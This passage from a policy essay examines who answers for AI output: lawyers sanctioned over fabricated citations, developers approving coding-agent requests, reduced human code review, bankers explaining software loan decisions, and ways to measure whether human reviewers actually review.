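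The recent fall is also hard to interpret. Better tools would reduce invented cases even if no lawyer feared a fine, and mistakes may have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes false claims and quotations that are hard to find, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished briefs in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have thought about the argument.

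A lawyer can confirm in a few seconds that a case exists, but reading it takes much longer. If sanctions have led some lawyers to check only that cases exist, those lawyers have responded to what courts can see most easily. The accident model predicts that people will neglect any precaution that leaves no record, such as reading a case.

### What the signer stands to lose

Penalties vary a great deal. The table gives some of the better-known ones, most of them from Vaquill's review of the court orders.

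| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204, the largest American figure involving a lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
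| Law Society Tribunal, Ontario, 2026 | 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs |

An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the $31,150 Ontario figure the highest from any Canadian court or tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights went further and banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of citation mistakes, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026).

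Most lawyers in the database faced lighter consequences. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a monetary amount in 158, with a median of $3,000. Some of these amounts are the other side's legal fees rather than fines, and many entries record only a warning.

Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. A $3,000 fine justifies that hour only if checking cuts the chance of the fine by at least ten percentage points. If the lawyer instead risks a suspension that would cost $100,000 in lost work, a cut of 0.3 percentage points is enough. The threat of suspension therefore probably does more than the typical fine to make lawyers careful, so a rule that names an employee who has no licence would probably work less well.

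Several courts also based the penalty partly on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the problem. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Lighter penalties for honesty help courts correct the record quickly, but they also make it less risky to skip the check and apologise later.

Some lawyers did not start checking their citations even when they knew a judge was watching. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, and the court called this a coverup. These are extreme examples that made the news, and lawyers who quietly fixed their mistakes attract less attention.

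### Lawyers, their firms and an intern

Courts have disagreed about whether the lawyer or the firm should pay. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who filed a brief containing nonexistent quotations. When told about them, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but did not correct the brief's errors about the cases. The lawyer led the AI subcommittee at the firm, which had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm.

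The outcome seems fair, because the lawyer could have opened the cases but did not. But it also teaches firms the questionable lesson that a written policy and a training session may protect them from sanctions without preventing the error, and at a much lower cost than having a second lawyer read every brief.

In May 2025, a special master (a private lawyer whom a court appoints to handle part of a case) took the opposite approach in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George had used AI to prepare an outline, and colleagues at the much larger K&L Gates put its citations into a brief without checking them. The special master ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 and did not punish any individual. Everyone could assume that someone else had checked the citations, so penalizing the firms was more likely to address the cause.

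Judges also seem willing to consider how much control a signer had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. In *Crabill*, a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was still punished. The intern had not signed the filing, so the signature made it harder to shift the blame to a subordinate.

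There is little evidence on whether firms changed their procedures after a sanction, and courts imposed some of the clearest changes. The Ninth Circuit placed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule for its own courts.

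Specialised legal research tools have not solved the problem either. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. The best test of whether sanctions change firms' behaviour would compare error rates at sanctioned firms with those at similar unsanctioned firms, before and after the sanction. Charlotin's database does not allow this comparison, partly because it does not record firm size.

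### Approving a coding agent's requests

Software developers approve AI output far more often than lawyers do, and they leave better records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running commands that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

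Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that people approve without looking. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They evidently can disagree with it on substantial questions, but they seem to pay less attention to dozens of small requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them blocked it. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic used the result to argue for its own automated check. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own systems, and a developer whose customer database is at risk might do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits the older laboratory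 work on over-reliance.

Some users who stop approving each step are supervising in another way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study, found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often but also interrupt it more often. According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises above 40 per cent with experience. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may catch more mistakes than someone who approves hundreds of steps one by one.

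Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so the user sees only some of the requests. The user is as identifiable as before, but the vendor's default now determines how many of the agent's actions they see. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Twice the output and less review

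The best evidence on a whole company is more reassuring about results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

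| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, while the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been the main safeguard against bad code, the sharp drop in review should have caused more reversals.

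Anthropic's figures suggest that people often approve without reading, while He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when people read less. Both can be true if the code is mostly good and automated reviewers and tests catch many of the remaining mistakes. In that case, some human approval was already a formality, and the company lost little by dropping it.

Rare disasters could still have become more likely with almost no effect on the figures. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and reverses 2 per cent of them. If careless approval lets through two more changes that delete customers' data, reversing both raises the rate only to 2.02 per cent. The Kiro outage was an event of this kind. He et al. acknowledge that counting reversals misses defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

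The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, so the number of reversed changes nearly tripled even though the share reversed fell slightly. In the accident model's terms, the activity level tripled while harm per change stayed about the same, at least by this measure. The company was an enthusiastic adopter with no limit on its AI spending, so other companies may see smaller gains or more problems.

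Review is thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human review was less common for changes that showed traces of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on those changes as they had on code in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46 per cent, so reviewers paid less attention to code in general.

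Software teams already meet most of the requirements of a traceability rule, because their systems record who proposed each change and who approved it. At the company He and colleagues studied, those records did not stop review from becoming less thorough as volume grew. The number of code reviewers grew by half while the work tripled, and management had set a target for output but not for review. Reviewers who wanted to read every change properly would have had to hold up colleagues who were trying to meet that target.

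### Explaining a decision the software made

Some employees answer for AI output they did not approve. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers for about an hour and a half each. Six were doctors who made the final decision, and five worked with systems that assigned or guided work. The other five worked in banks where software approved or refused loans and the employee had to tell the customer the result.

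One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The bankers often had no reasons to give. Two described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical or natural disaster. An experienced banker would have taken that into account, but the software offered few ways to record such circumstances or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that a worker remains accountable after the authority to decide has moved to the AI. The retailer's manager was in a similar position, although the bankers had to explain the decisions rather than pay for them. Customers complained to bankers who could not fix the software, so the complaints gave the bank little reason to improve it unless the banker passed them on and somebody listened.

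Formal authority to overrule the AI may not be enough either. A recruiting director could depart from the AI's recommendation but said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee in that position has a reason to go along with the AI, as in the experiments on medical advice.

The study is small, and each type of system came almost entirely from one industry, so banking itself may explain some of the bankers' difficulties. Lee and colleagues did not interview the executives who bought the systems. The interviews can show how a named human ends up without control, but not how often this happens or whether employers took more care because an employee had to face customers.

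### Agents that do not identify themselves

Unlike the banks' customers, who knew whom to ask, people who deal with an agent online may not know that it is one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely deployed agents and finds that most do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI. It finds no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

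Disclosing that an email came from an AI is a much smaller step than naming the person who runs the AI. But someone who thinks a human wrote the email may never try to trace the operator. The index describes products' default settings, which a deployer may be able to change. It appeared in February 2026, before Singapore's latest guidance and China's standard on agent identities, and practice may have improved since.

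### Telling review from rubber-stamping

Singapore's framework proposes measuring how often a human reviewer overrides the agent and how long the reviewer takes to respond. These measures could reveal whether the reviewer is really reviewing, and either would be more informative than a name on a form. A deployer could collect both from its existing logs.

Suppose the furniture retailer's agent proposes 600 merges a day and an engineer has to approve each one. An engineer who did nothing else for eight hours would have 48 seconds per merge, enough to compare two addresses. If the engineer typically responds in two seconds, they are not comparing the addresses.

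The override rate is harder to interpret. If 2 per cent of the proposed merges are wrong, an attentive engineer rejects 12 a day. An engineer who rejected 12 at random would have the same override rate but would stop a bad merge only about once every four days. If the agent rarely made mistakes, even a perfect reviewer would have an override rate close to zero.

The retailer can solve this by planting mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers. If it adds 50 known bad merges a month, an attentive engineer will catch most of them, while one who picks at random will catch about one. The planted merges have to resemble real ones, and the retailer has to make sure none goes through.

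Penalties would make all these measures less reliable. An engineer who could lose a bonus for answering too quickly might wait twenty seconds before clicking, and one with a target for overrides could reject harmless merges. Planted mistakes are harder to game because the engineer does not know which merges contain them.

The measures can also reveal problems that the engineer did not cause. If the retailer expanded the agent's work to 6,000 merges a day without hiring anyone, the engineer would have less than five seconds for each. The log would show thousands of hurried approvals under the engineer's name, although the retailer had set the number.
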